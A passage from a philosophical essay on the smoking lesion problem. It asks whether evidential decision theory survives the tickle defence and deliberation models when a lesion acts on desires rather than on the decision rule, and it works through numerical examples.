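# Can a decision theory tell a lesion that changes preferences from one that changes the decision algorithm?

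## The smoking lesion problem and the two routes a lesion could take

The smoking lesion problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choice will bring. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but smokers still get cancer far more often than non-smokers because a hidden condition, the lesion, causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke. An agent who knows all this must decide whether to smoke. She would enjoy smoking a little, she dreads cancer a great deal, and she cannot find out whether she has the lesion.

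Most people think she may as well smoke, since not smoking won't remove the lesion. Philosophers care about the case because one of the two main theories of rational choice, evidential decision theory (EDT), appears to give the opposite answer. An agent who follows EDT picks the act she would be happiest to learn she was going to perform, and learning that she was going to smoke would be bad news because it would mean she probably has the lesion. An agent who follows the rival theory, causal decision theory (CDT), considers only what her act can cause, so she smokes.

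Ahmed (2014) defends EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, so he has to answer the smoking lesion problem, which he discusses among his "medical cases". In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on chapter 4 of the book, Wolfgang Schwarz describes the case roughly as follows. The agent is convinced that smoking and lung cancer are correlated because a gene variant causes both, by separate mechanisms. She slightly prefers smoking to not smoking, and she strongly prefers not getting cancer. Because the mechanisms are separate, no part of the path from gene to tumour involves smoking, so abstaining can't interrupt it. Schwarz adds that almost everyone regards abstaining as the wrong advice, which is why the case looks so bad for EDT.

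### From Newcomb's boxes to the lesion

The smoking lesion problem descends from Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor examines a person and then sets out two boxes, a transparent one holding a thousand dollars and an opaque one. The predictor has put a million dollars in the opaque box if he expects her to take that box alone, and nothing if he expects her to take both. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it holds the million, but taking both boxes always yields a thousand dollars more than the opaque box alone, whatever the predictor has put in it. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

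Because intuitions about Newcomb's problem are so divided, philosophers looked for cases with the same structure and a clearer answer. Nozick had already given one in his 1969 paper. A man may have inherited a fatal disease, and the same inheritance would also make him tend to choose an academic life. He is deciding whether to become an academic or an athlete, and he would rather be an academic. Choosing athletics looks like evidence that he doesn't have the disease, but it does nothing to protect him from it. Nozick concluded that an agent should not rank her acts by conditional probabilities in a case like this. The smoking lesion problem replaces the academic career with smoking and the inherited disease with cancer.

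### Good news and good effects

In both theories, the agent maximises expected utility, which is the average of how much she wants each possible outcome, weighted by how likely she thinks it is. The theories differ in how they calculate those weights.

For EDT the weights are probabilities conditional on the act. Write $u(a,s)$ for the utility of doing act $a$ when the world is in state $s$. The value of the act is then

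$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, u(a,s).$$

The agent supposes that she has learned she will do $a$, revises her view of the world accordingly, and asks how good things look. For CDT she leaves her view of the world where it was:

$$U(a) = \sum_k P(k)\, u(a,k).$$

Each $k$ is what David Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things she cares about do and don't depend on what she does. She can't influence which hypothesis is true. Neal quotes Lewis insisting in 1981 that CDT needs the unconditional credence (degree of belief) in each hypothesis, not the credence conditional on the act. In the smoking lesion only two hypotheses matter. Either she has the lesion and will get cancer whatever she does, or she lacks it and won't.

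Weirich (2015), in a review also titled *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes the dispute as one between auspicious options and efficacious ones. The two usually coincide. Taking an umbrella, for example, is good news about arriving dry because the umbrella keeps the rain off. They differ when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause, and a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer is meant to produce such a case.

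The statistician Arvid Sjölander writes the same contrast in the notation of causal inference in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026). EDT maximises $E(U \mid A=a)$, the expected utility among agents who actually perform $a$, while CDT maximises $E(U(a))$, the expected utility if something outside the agent had set her act to $a$ and left everything upstream unchanged. The lesion is upstream of smoking, so setting the act from outside does not change it, and the correlation does not affect the calculation.

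### The numbers

One set of figures will serve throughout. Half the population has the lesion. Everyone with the lesion gets cancer, and nobody else does. Cancer is worth −100 to the agent and smoking is worth +10, and the two simply add up:

| | Lesion (cancer) | No lesion (no cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −90 | +10 |
| Abstain | −100 | 0 |

The chance of having the lesion is 0.82 for someone who smokes and 0.18 for someone who abstains. If half the population has the lesion, then half must smoke, so 82% of people with the lesion smoke and 18% of people without it do. The lesion therefore makes smoking much more likely, but doesn't make it certain or account for all of it.

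An agent who puts these figures straight into the EDT formula gets

$$V(\text{smoke}) = 0.82 \times (-90) + 0.18 \times 10 = -72$$

$$V(\text{abstain}) = 0.18 \times (-100) + 0.82 \times 0 = -18$$

and she abstains. With the CDT formula she uses the plain one-half both times:

$$U(\text{smoke}) = 0.5 \times (-90) + 0.5 \times 10 = -40$$

$$U(\text{abstain}) = 0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 0 = -50$$

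and she smokes. The margin of 10 in favour of smoking is just the pleasure of smoking. It would be 10 whatever share of the population had the lesion, since smoking is better by 10 in each column of the table.

The EDT margin is more interesting. Writing $L$ for having the lesion, a little algebra gives

$$V(\text{smoke}) - V(\text{abstain}) = 10 - 100\,\big[P(L \mid \text{smoke}) - P(L \mid \text{abstain})\big].$$

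EDT's recommendation depends on the difference in the square brackets. With the base figures, the difference is 0.64 and smoking comes out 54 worse than not smoking. If it falls below 0.1, EDT favours smoking. If it is zero, both theories favour smoking by 10. So EDT gives bad advice in the smoking lesion only if the difference is above 0.1 for the person who is choosing.

The calculation above is *naive* EDT because it uses 0.82, a population statistic, where the EDT formula requires the agent's own credence given everything she knows. She may know a good deal about herself that a statistician with a table of smokers does not. Sjölander criticizes decision theorists for often calling their probabilities subjective without formally separating them from objective ones, and he adds a variable to his model, $M$, for the agent's own picture of the world.

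Neal addresses the same gap in Newcomb's problem. He uses one symbol for an outside observer's probabilities and another for the participant's. He stipulates that, given her choice, nothing else the participant knows changes her probability that the prediction was correct. For example, she might know that she hated her decision theory course or that she felt a first inclination towards one box. The smoking lesion needs a similar requirement if it is to trouble EDT. $P(L \mid \text{smoke}, B)$ must stay well above $P(L \mid \text{abstain}, B)$, where $B$ is everything the agent knows about herself before she acts. If some fact in $B$ makes these probabilities equal, it *screens off* the act from the lesion, which means that once she knows that fact, her act gives her no further evidence about the lesion. The usual version of the story doesn't include this requirement, and whether it could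 hold depends on how the lesion causes people to smoke.

### How the lesion gets anyone to smoke

In Sjölander's model the causal influence of the lesion on smoking is a single line:

$$A := f_A(G, \varepsilon_A)$$

Here $A$ is whether the agent smokes, $G$ is whether she has the lesion, and $\varepsilon_A$ is everything else that affects her smoking. The function $f_A$ can be anything. Leaving it unrestricted is sensible for a statistician, who wants results that hold whatever the mechanism. It also fairly represents the philosophical problem as people normally pose it, since they say that the lesion causes smoking without describing the mechanism.

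To describe one, it helps to take a deliberate act apart. Three things fix it:

- The agent's *beliefs* are her credences about how the world is and how it might turn out.
- Her *preferences* are her utilities, how much she wants each outcome. (Some writers use the word for her ranking of acts. That ranking is a product of all three items on this list, so the two senses need keeping apart.)
- Her *decision rule* is the way she gets from beliefs and preferences to an act. EDT and CDT are both decision rules.

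The calculations above show that an agent's decision rule is separate from her beliefs and desires. Suppose two people accept every figure in the story, including the 0.82 and the 0.18, and both value smoking at +10 and cancer at −100. If one follows CDT and the other follows naive EDT, the first smokes and the second abstains. Sjölander allows for this by representing the agent's decision theory and picture of the world with separate variables, $D$ and $M$.

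A lesion could change how much people want to smoke while everyone follows the same decision rule. This is the *lesion affecting desire*. Suppose everyone follows CDT, and smoking is worth +10 to 82% of the people with the lesion and 18% of the people without it. The rest find it unpleasant and put it at −10. The people who like smoking then smoke and the others don't, which produces exactly the correlation in the base figures. Schwarz thinks the gene most plausibly causes smoking through an urge or desire, and this is probably what most readers picture when they first hear the story.

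Not every formal version allows this, though. In Sjölander's causal diagram, the lesion affects utility only through smoking and cancer. He mentions that some people may have a genetic inclination to find smoking pleasurable, but he puts it in a random term that is statistically independent of the lesion. A lesion that made cigarettes more enjoyable would need a direct arrow from the lesion to utility. In his model, the lesion must lead people to smoke in some other way, perhaps through a craving that brings no extra pleasure or through something that isn't a desire at all.

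The other possibility is the *lesion affecting decision rule*. Everyone has the same beliefs and the same preferences (+10 and −100), but the lesion changes which rule people follow. Suppose it leads 82% of those who have it to follow CDT, compared with 18% of those who don't, and the rest of both groups follow naive EDT. The CDT followers smoke and the EDT followers abstain. The resulting table of smokers, abstainers and cancers is identical to the one from the lesion affecting desire, so a researcher who had only that table could not tell the two populations apart.

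A lesion might also change beliefs, for example by making people think cigarettes more pleasant than they are. For present purposes this resembles the desire case, because the lesion alters something the agent reasons *from*, and she may be able to notice it. A lesion might also bypass her reasoning altogether. Schwarz reports the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's suggestion that the gene could affect whether an intention to smoke actually ends in smoking. Ahmed replies that the agent is then really choosing whether to *try* to smoke, and trying is no evidence of the gene. A lesion might also have several of these effects at once. A commenter in the forum discussion *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* describes one that combines a liking for smoking with weakness in resisting it and a talent for rationalising, so that actively choosing to smoke gives an observer new evidence even when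 everything about the person's wants is already known. Such mixtures are probably closer to real addiction, but they are harder to reason about, and the philosophical difficulty shows in the two pure cases.

Nozick had seen the difficulty in 1969, when he admitted in a note that his own example was not fully satisfactory. He observed that preferring the academic life should be just as strong a sign of the inherited tendency as choosing it, so a man who prefers it and then turns it down has no reason to think he lacks the tendency. The example seemed to need a tendency to decide on the academic life, which nobody could estimate from the man's preferences, only from his parents' genes or his actual decisions. This tendency would also have to be unlikely in a man who decided against the academic life, even if he did so because of an expected utility calculation. Nozick could not see how to work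 out the details coherently.

His note contains both halves of a dilemma. If the lesion works through desire, an agent who knows what she wants may already have all the evidence about the lesion that her act could give her. EDT may then favour smoking (philosophers call this the tickle defence), in which case the problem is not a counterexample to EDT. If the lesion works through the decision rule, she can't infer from her desires whether she has it, and her act can still be a sign of it. But the rule she follows is then also a symptom. To ask what an EDT agent would do in this problem is to stipulate her rule, which is what the lesion influences, and it may make no sense to keep treating her act as further evidence. The problem would then be ill-posed, because its stipulations could not all be true of the agent who faces it.

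## A lesion that works through the agent's desires

If the lesion gets people to smoke by making them want to, then an agent who notices that she wants to smoke already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no more. This is the tickle defence of EDT. The name comes from a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the person choosing feels a tickle in her left little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the opaque box. Across people in general, taking one box is still correlated with finding the million, but once she has felt the tickle, her own choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box.

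Most decisions involve no tickle. The philosopher Ellery Eells thought that a rational agent always knows her own beliefs and desires, and that this knowledge is just as good as a tickle. Philosophers call a statement that describes these beliefs and desires a *metatickle*. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Eells claimed that EDT prescribes the same actions as CDT in all the alleged counterexamples to EDT, including Newcomb's problem.

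### Eells's argument

Eells begins by asking how a common cause, such as the lesion, could lead a rational person to act. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, quotes his assumption that the cause must give her beliefs and desires that make the act her best option. Eells also assumes that she believes this about herself, and he denies that the cause could work by changing her decision rule. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) summarizes the idea by saying that a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and rational deliberation, and that she knows this.

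The argument also works only if she knows what those beliefs and desires are. Eells acknowledged this in a 1985 passage quoted in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, where he says only that EDT will give correct prescriptions *if* the decision maker monitors her deliberation properly, which includes knowing what she believes and wants.

The rest is a short piece of probability, which Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out. Let $T$ be the full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, and let $L$ again be having the lesion. If the lesion can influence smoking only through what $T$ describes, then among people who share the same $T$, those with the lesion are no more likely to smoke than those without it:

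$$P(\text{smoke} \mid T, L) = P(\text{smoke} \mid T, \neg L)$$

The agent knows $T$, so $P(T) = 1$ and conditioning on it changes nothing. For her, then,

$$P(\text{smoke} \mid L) = P(\text{smoke} \mid \neg L)$$

Probabilistic independence runs both ways. If the lesion makes no difference to the probability of smoking, smoking makes no difference to the probability of the lesion:

$$P(L \mid \text{smoke}) = P(L \mid \text{abstain})$$

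With no difference between those two probabilities, EDT favours smoking by 10, just as CDT does.

In the base figures, everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does, so the derivation needs no further assumption. If the lesion only raises the risk of cancer, we must also assume that once we know whether someone has the lesion, her smoking gives no further evidence about whether she gets cancer. A cause that screens off its two effects from each other in this way forms a *conjunctive fork* with them. Eells assumed such a fork in his book. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober later defended EDT without that assumption and concluded that the assumptions EDT does need aren't about the nature of causality.

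### An agent who knows what she wants

The base figures are consistent with a lesion that affects smoking through a desire. Suppose 90% of people with the lesion have a strong desire to smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. Of those with the desire, 90% smoke, and of those without it, 10% do. Someone with the lesion then smokes with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, and someone without it with probability 0.18, as before.

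Now take an agent who knows that she has the desire. Her probability of having the lesion is 0.9, which is worse than the 0.82 she would have got by looking at a table of smokers. It stays at 0.9 whether she smokes or not, because the people who have the desire and abstain carry the lesion just as often as the people who have it and give in. So

$$V(\text{smoke}) = 0.9 \times (-90) + 0.1 \times 10 = -80$$

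$$V(\text{abstain}) = 0.9 \times (-100) + 0.1 \times 0 = -90$$

and EDT tells her to smoke. She expects things to go badly either way, and she may as well enjoy the cigarette.

In this calculation, a tenth of the people with the desire don't smoke, for reasons the example leaves out. Whatever stops them must have nothing to do with the lesion, or the derivation fails at its first line. There must also be some such factor, because if the agent's beliefs, desires and decision rule settled her act completely, and she knew all of them, the probability of her abstaining would be zero and "the probability of the lesion given that she abstains" would be undefined. The defence therefore needs her to know enough about herself that her act gives her no further evidence about the lesion, but not so much that she is already certain what she will do.

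### An agent who half knows what she wants

People often misjudge their own desires. Suppose introspection identifies the agent's desire correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are random. She introspects and finds a desire to smoke. How confident should she be that she has the lesion?

She starts out 80% sure that the desire is really there. If she goes on to smoke, that confirms the introspective report, and her probability of having the desire goes up to about 0.97. If she abstains, the report starts to look like one of the mistakes, and the probability drops to about 0.31. Her probability of having the lesion moves with it, to about 0.88 if she smokes and 0.35 if she abstains. The values are then about −78 for smoking and −35 for abstaining, so EDT is back to advising her not to smoke. (An agent who isn't sure she wants to smoke may also be unsure how much she'd enjoy it. That doesn't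 rescue the defence, because smoking costs her 53 points in bad news about the lesion and the enjoyment is worth 10 at most.)

How good would introspection have to be? The same calculation with other accuracies gives:

| Accuracy of introspection | Chance of lesion if she smokes | Chance of lesion if she abstains | EDT's margin for smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (worthless) | 0.82 | 0.18 | −54 |
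| 80% | 0.88 | 0.35 | −43 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.64 | −15 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.83 | +3 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | +10 |

EDT switches to smoking when the agent's beliefs about its own desires are about 98.4% accurate. The exact threshold depends on how bad cancer is compared with how pleasant smoking is. Because cancer is so much worse, small doubts about one's own desires are enough to defeat the tickle defence. I doubt that many smokers know their desires that accurately.

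### Lewis's objection

Lewis had already raised this problem in 1981, in *Causal decision theory*. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, he grants that the tickle defence shows that no fully rational agent can face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thinks decision theory should also advise partly rational agents. Such an agent's choices may be influenced by something besides her beliefs and desires, or she may not be able to tell how strong her beliefs and desires are until she acts. The agent with 80% introspection has the second problem. She applies EDT correctly and still abstains.

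Huttegger replies that every normative theory idealises. CDT, for example, requires the agent to weigh every relevant causal hypothesis, which may also be beyond her. He would rather compare the best version of each theory, with an agent who can carry it out. That is a reasonable way to compare theories, but in the smoking lesion only EDT needs the agent to introspect accurately. An agent who follows CDT can be badly wrong about her desire and her chance of having the lesion, and she will still smoke as long as she likes smoking, because smoking is better by 10 whether or not she has the lesion.

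Ahmed, citing Paul Horwich, suggests that an agent who doesn't know her own desires couldn't apply a decision theory's rules. Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, calls this confused. On his view, decision theory requires her to choose the act that maximises expected utility relative to her actual beliefs and desires, and she could do that reliably while knowing nothing about them, as could a robot that can't inspect its own utilities. Huttegger answers that an agent who wants *guidance* from a theory must have access to the numbers that go into it. He also borrows Robert Stalnaker's remark that if beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about beliefs. So the agent's desire screens off the act as long as her credence in the lesion already reflects it, even if she has never put that desire into words. This makes the self-knowledge less unusual, but her beliefs about her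 desires could still be wrong.

Ahmed endorses the tickle defence and concludes that the smoking lesion isn't a realistic Newcomb problem. As Neal notes, Ahmed treats a conflict between EDT and CDT as essential to such problems. The two theories don't conflict for an agent who feels the tickle, so by that standard she isn't in a real smoking lesion case. The forum post *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* uses the same observation to criticise the defence, arguing that it doesn't apply to the standard medical case and is trivial in the versions where it does apply.

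Neal also quotes a challenge from José Luis Bermúdez, who asks for a fully described problem in which a rational decision-maker could have the conditional probabilities that a Newcomb problem requires. The agent with 80% introspection seems to be a fair candidate. Her probabilities follow from Bayes' theorem and ordinary facts about her, and the only possible objection to her rationality is that she doesn't know herself very well.

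### Abstaining for a reason

Perhaps she doesn't need to know her desires so precisely. The forum post *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* argues that her reason for abstaining is what matters. If she abstains because she can't stand tobacco, that's good news. If she likes tobacco and abstains to avoid cancer, the news is neutral, because in the story people who enjoy smoking and quit get cancer just as often as those who continue. An agent considering abstaining for her health knows that this would be her reason, so she has nothing to gain from abstaining.

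Ahmed has a more careful argument along these lines, which Schwarz reconstructs. Suppose EDT recommends abstaining. Suppose also that the agent knows that smoking would be worse news than abstaining, and that if she abstains it will be for that reason. Then if she abstains, she learns only that she acts on news value. This might be evidence that she leans towards EDT, but it is no evidence about whether she has the gene. So smoking isn't worse news, which contradicts the supposition.

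Schwarz isn't sure he follows this argument, and it does seem to have a gap. If she abstains for a reason, she also learns that the reason was strong enough to outweigh her desire. Schwarz builds a case around this possibility. The gene causes cancer and, separately, a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone with the gene smokes. The agent doesn't have the gene and likes smoking only slightly, but she doesn't know either of these things. If she abstains, she can be almost certain she doesn't have the gene, so EDT recommends abstaining. Ahmed's argument doesn't apply, because whether smoking is worse news for her depends on her desires, which she doesn't know.

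Schwarz says he isn't fully convinced that the case is coherent. The psychology is hard to believe, since the agent would have to be unable to tell a mild liking for cigarettes from a desire strong enough to outweigh cancer. The case with 80% introspection requires much less.

### Learning one's desires by deliberating

Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, tried to get the missing self-knowledge from deliberation. He held that an agent acts on the credences and desires she has at the end of deliberation, not the ones she started with. She should therefore choose a *ratifiable* act, meaning one that will look best to her once she has decided on it. Unlike Eells, Jeffrey didn't need to mention common causes.

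The base figures show how this is meant to work. Suppose her decision is evidence about the lesion and her act adds no further evidence. If she has decided to smoke, she puts the probability of the lesion at 0.82, so smoking is worth −72 and abstaining −82. If she has decided to abstain, she puts it at 0.18, so smoking is worth −8 and abstaining −18. Smoking looks better by 10 whichever decision she has made, so only smoking is ratifiable. The comparison assumes that there is a *tremble*, a small chance of doing the act she didn't choose, and that trembling is no sign of the lesion.

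Ahmed also suggests that an agent who doesn't know about her desire will find out by deliberating, since deciding to smoke makes her confident that she will. Schwarz objects that smoking is still bad news while she is only fairly confident that she'll smoke. Once she is certain, she would learn nothing new from smoking, but by then she has already made up her mind and the evidential value of abstaining is undefined.

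To get any further, someone had to say how an agent's credences change while she thinks, and the philosopher Brian Skyrms did so in the 1980s. He worked on Newcomb's problem, but the smoking lesion has the same structure. Let $p$ be the agent's current credence that she'll end up smoking. At each moment she leans towards whichever act looks better:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \propto V(\text{smoke}) - V(\text{abstain})$$

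If $P(L \mid \text{smoke})$ and $P(L \mid \text{abstain})$ never change, $p$ falls towards zero and she abstains. Skyrms let them change, in the spirit of Eells and Jeffrey, and assumed that the gap between them shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain what she'll do, because by then she knows her own desires.

This is not enough. Suppose the gap is $2.56\,p(1-p)$, so that it is 0.64 when she is undecided and zero when she is certain. EDT favours smoking only when the gap is below 0.1, which requires $p$ to be under about 0.04 or over about 0.96. An agent who starts undecided drifts towards abstaining until $p$ reaches about 0.04. If $p$ falls any lower, smoking looks better and $p$ rises again, so she stays there, nearly sure that she'll abstain but, in Skyrms's phrase, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent who starts more than about 96% sure that she'll smoke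 ends up smoking.

Eells answered in 1984 with a model in which agents feel some urgency to act and so avoid getting stuck. Huttegger objects that an agent's impatience isn't part of her preferences about the outcomes, so Eells had in effect proposed a new decision theory. Huttegger also doubts that urgency alone would push her towards the act that CDT recommends.

Huttegger's own change is to separate learning about oneself from becoming certain what one will do. In his model, the two conditional probabilities converge during deliberation, regardless of how $p$ changes. If $P(L \mid \text{smoke})$ is higher, it falls while $P(L \mid \text{abstain})$ rises, and once they are equal they stay equal. He calls this the *independence dynamics*. Suppose the gap halves with each round of thought, from 0.64 to 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. EDT's margin for smoking then goes from −54 to −22, −6 and +2. The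 agent leans towards abstaining for the first few rounds, then starts to favour smoking and ends up certain that she'll smoke.

In Skyrms's model, the agent stops deliberating as soon as the two acts look equally good. Huttegger sees no reason for her to stop there, since her act is still correlated with the lesion and she might learn something from further reflection. He also shows that a slight shift from this point towards independence between the act and the lesion makes smoking look better, so she starts deliberating again.

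### When the details of deliberation matter

Huttegger says very little about how the two probabilities approach each other. Khan worked out when this matters. She represents the agent's beliefs as a point in a cube. One axis is the probability that the agent will choose a particular act (smoking, in the lesion case), and the other two are the conditional probabilities of the state given each act.

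Two surfaces in the cube are important. On one of them, which Huttegger named the *Eells-Jeffrey manifold*, the conditional probabilities are equal and the act is no evidence about the state. The other is Khan's *plane of indifference*, where the two acts have the same expected utility. For problems with the structure of Newcomb's, let $a$ be the value of the good state, $b$ the value of the bad state and $c$ the bonus for taking the tempting act. Khan proves that the agent is indifferent exactly when the conditional probabilities differ by

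$$\frac{c}{a-b}$$

In the smoking lesion, $a$ is 0, $b$ is −100 and $c$ is 10, so the agent is indifferent when the difference is 0.1, the same threshold as before. On the Eells-Jeffrey manifold the difference is zero. The two surfaces are therefore parallel, and the whole manifold lies on the side where smoking is better. Whatever path the agent's probabilities take to independence, she ends up smoking.

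Khan contrasts this with Death in Damascus. Death tells Tereza, who is in Damascus, that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he is good at predicting where people will be. Surviving adds 10 to her utility and fleeing subtracts 1. Here she is indifferent when the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays and the probability that he is there if she flees *add up* to 0.9. The points that meet this condition form a plane that cuts through the manifold at a right angle.

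Suppose Tereza thinks the probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.01 if she stays and 0.99 if she flees. Khan thinks the most plausible path is for her to bring the two figures together at their average of 0.5. Their sum is always 1 along this path, so she remains on the same side of the plane and stays in Damascus. If the second figure had started at 0.85, the sum would have been 0.86 and she would have fled. She would also flee if she started from 0.01 and 0.99 but took a different path, lowering the 0.99 until both figures were 0.01, though Khan doesn't think it rational to trust one figure over the other in this way.

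Under the deliberative version of CDT that James Joyce defends, Tereza should flee with probability 0.474. A follower of EDT who deliberates reaches that figure only if her starting point, or the path and relative speeds of her deliberation, happen to be exactly right. Khan concludes that the tickle approach hasn't reconciled EDT with CDT in general. Khan's result does help the defence in the smoking lesion case, though, because its proponents don't have to settle the details of deliberation as long as it leads to independence.

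Khan sets aside the question of whether it does lead there. In the smoking lesion, the agent only has to bring the gap below 0.1. But the independence dynamics assumes that the gap closes, and someone whose introspection is 80% accurate may be no more accurate after a week of thought.

Huttegger accepts that deliberation sometimes fails to close the gap. He expects it to succeed when an agent acts with what he calls *integrity*, meaning that her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she regards as correct. An agent who thinks hidden factors also influence her choice must view herself partly as an outside observer would, and her act can remain evidence for her. Integrity isn't sufficient, because an agent could act purely on her desires and still misread them. Huttegger rules this out only by assuming that she has introspective access to what she wants.

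## Whether a lesion could work through the decision rule

Two people can act with integrity, in Huttegger's sense, and still make opposite choices because one thinks CDT is the correct rule and the other thinks EDT is. If a lesion influenced which rule a person accepted, the tickle defence would not help her, however well she knew her desires. Eells and Ahmed both rely on that defence and argue that no lesion could work this way.

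### A gene for taking the dominant act

Nozick's 1969 paper describes a cause of roughly this kind, an imagined gene that inclines people towards dominant acts. An act is *dominant* if it turns out better than the alternatives whatever state the world is in. Smoking is dominant in the lesion problem because it is better by 10 in both columns of the table. Nozick imagines two brothers in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player's dominant act is selfish, but both do worse if both are selfish than if neither is. If one brother takes the dominant act, he probably has the gene, so his brother probably has it too and will probably act the same way.

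Nozick points out that the evidence gets weaker along this chain. Suppose half of all people have the gene, brothers always share it, and the chance of taking the dominant act is 0.82 with the gene and 0.18 without it. A man who takes the dominant act should be 82% sure that he has the gene, but only about 70% sure that his brother will do the same, because his brother might have the gene and not act on it.

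The smoking lesion needs only the first link. Suppose the gene for choosing dominant acts also causes cancer. People with the gene like tobacco no more than anyone else does, but they tend to smoke because they tend to accept the argument that smoking is better whether or not they have the gene.

This also seems to fix the problem Nozick found in his example of the academic and the athlete, where a man's preference for the academic life revealed as much as his choice did. Nobody could tell from a person's preferences whether he has a gene for dominant acts. And someone who rejects the dominant act after an expected utility calculation probably lacks the gene, because people with the gene don't usually find such calculations convincing. Neal thinks Nozick considered a cause that influences which decision theory people use no less plausible than the other causes in such examples.

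### Eells: a rational agent has only one rule

Eells considered this possibility in *Rational Decision and Causality* and gave two reasons for rejecting it. One is that a rational agent's credences and utilities determine which act she will judge correct, so a lesion can affect what she does only by changing her credences or utilities.

Khan quotes Eells's other reason in a footnote. Something made the agent rational, perhaps her training or her genes, and Eells says she'll believe that this influence is "overwhelming" and that the lesion's influence is therefore too small to change which act she chooses.

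Neal replies that the first reason works only if everyone has correctly worked out whether EDT, CDT or something else is the right theory for problems like this one. Having a generally rational disposition or trying hard isn't enough. The argument over Newcomb's problem shows that not everyone has worked this out, because whichever side is correct, many careful people on the other side have been wrong for decades.

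Eells's assumption is also stronger than he needs. Neal observes that perfectly rational participants in Newcomb's problem would all choose alike, which would make the predictor's job trivial. Likewise, if all smokers and non-smokers had the same beliefs and desires and followed the one correct rule, everyone would smoke or everyone would abstain, and there would be no correlation between smoking and cancer. To get a correlation among perfectly rational people, their beliefs or desires have to differ. So Eells has shown that if everyone is perfectly rational, a lesion must work through beliefs or desires, but this leaves open what a lesion could do to people who aren't perfectly rational.

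Could he say that the mistakes of other people don't matter, because the agent knows that she herself is rational? This would help only if being sure of one's own rationality were a sign of something. In Neal's version the lesion makes people more likely to adopt a rule that recommends smoking and also makes them think that this rule is rational. People without the lesion tend to adopt a rule that recommends abstaining, and they think *their* rule is rational. If everyone in both groups is convinced,

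$$P(\text{thinks her rule is rational} \mid L) = P(\text{thinks her rule is rational} \mid \neg L) = 1$$

and noticing this conviction in herself leaves the agent's probability of having the lesion at one half. *Being* right would be informative, since the correct rule is more common in one group than in the other. But she can't use that fact until she knows which rule is correct, and the two groups disagree about exactly that.

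A second way out of Eells's argument doesn't require anyone to be mistaken. He assumes that rationality allows only one decision rule. If it allowed more than one, perfectly rational people with the same credences and utilities could choose differently, and a lesion could influence which permitted rule each followed.

His point about overwhelming causes can be put to a numerical test. Suppose upbringing settles which rule most people follow, half of them CDT and half naive EDT, whether or not they have the lesion. For the remaining fraction $d$ of the population, the lesion settles it: those who have it follow CDT and those who don't follow EDT. If half the population has the lesion, then

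$$P(L \mid \text{smoke}) - P(L \mid \text{abstain}) = \frac{1+d}{2} - \frac{1-d}{2} = d$$

With the payoffs used so far, naive EDT recommends abstaining when this difference is above 0.1. So even if upbringing determined the choice for 89% of people, the lesion's influence on the other 11% would be enough for naive EDT to recommend abstaining. An "overwhelming" influence would have to be stronger than that.

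Eells also lists genetic make-up among the things that make people rational, and the lesion could be part of that make-up. Neal describes someone who notices that the people she considers rational get cancer more often than those she considers irrational. This would be surprising but not mysterious, because a gene might affect both thinking and cancer risk, or early cancer might affect the brain in a way that improves reasoning. The lesion would then be the cause of the person's rationality, so it wouldn't have to compete with that cause.

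Eells and Sober later said that EDT's presuppositions are about the nature of rational deliberation and are weak. But a presupposition that rational deliberators never disagree about which decision rule to use would not be weak.

### Ahmed: the smokers who have never heard of the correlation

Ahmed's objection doesn't depend on anyone being perfectly rational. He says that people who have the lesion will smoke more than people who don't, even if they have no idea that smoking is a sign of anything. But for people who don't know about the correlation, EDT and CDT lead to the same choice, so a lesion that only moved them from one theory to the other wouldn't change what they did. Ahmed concludes that the lesion must affect smoking by some route other than the decision rule.

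The base figures bear him out. Suppose again that 82% of people with the lesion follow CDT, compared with 18% of people without it, and that the rest follow naive EDT. What they do depends on what they believe about smoking and cancer:

| What everyone believes | CDT followers | EDT followers | Smokers among people with the lesion | Smokers among people without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no link | Smoke | Smoke | 100% | 100% |
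| Smoking causes most cancers | Abstain | Abstain | 0% | 0% |
| A lesion causes both | Smoke | Abstain | 82% | 18% |

The lesion has no visible effect in the first two rows. People with the lesion smoke more than people without it only in the third row, where people have heard the story and believe it.

It is reasonable to require an effect in the first row as well if the lesion is meant to explain a correlation that researchers happened to discover. People smoked tobacco for centuries before anyone compiled statistics on lung cancer, and a lesion that influenced only those who had read the statistics could not explain why the others smoked. Neal accepts this reasoning for a population in which some people are unaware of the correlation or think it is causal, but he replies that we can just as easily imagine one in which everybody knows about the correlation and knows it isn't causal. Ahmed's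 conclusion holds for a realistic lesion, as he says, but a thought experiment about rational choice only requires the lesion to be coherent.

Ahmed's argument is also weaker than it appears, even for a realistic lesion, because it shows only that some of the lesion's effects, not all of them, bypass the decision rule. Suppose, as before, that 90% of people with the lesion have a strong desire to smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. Among people who have never heard of the correlation, those with the desire smoke and the others don't, which gives Ahmed the effect he asks for. Now suppose the lesion also mildly affects how people reason, so that 70% of people with it follow CDT, compared with 30% of people without it.

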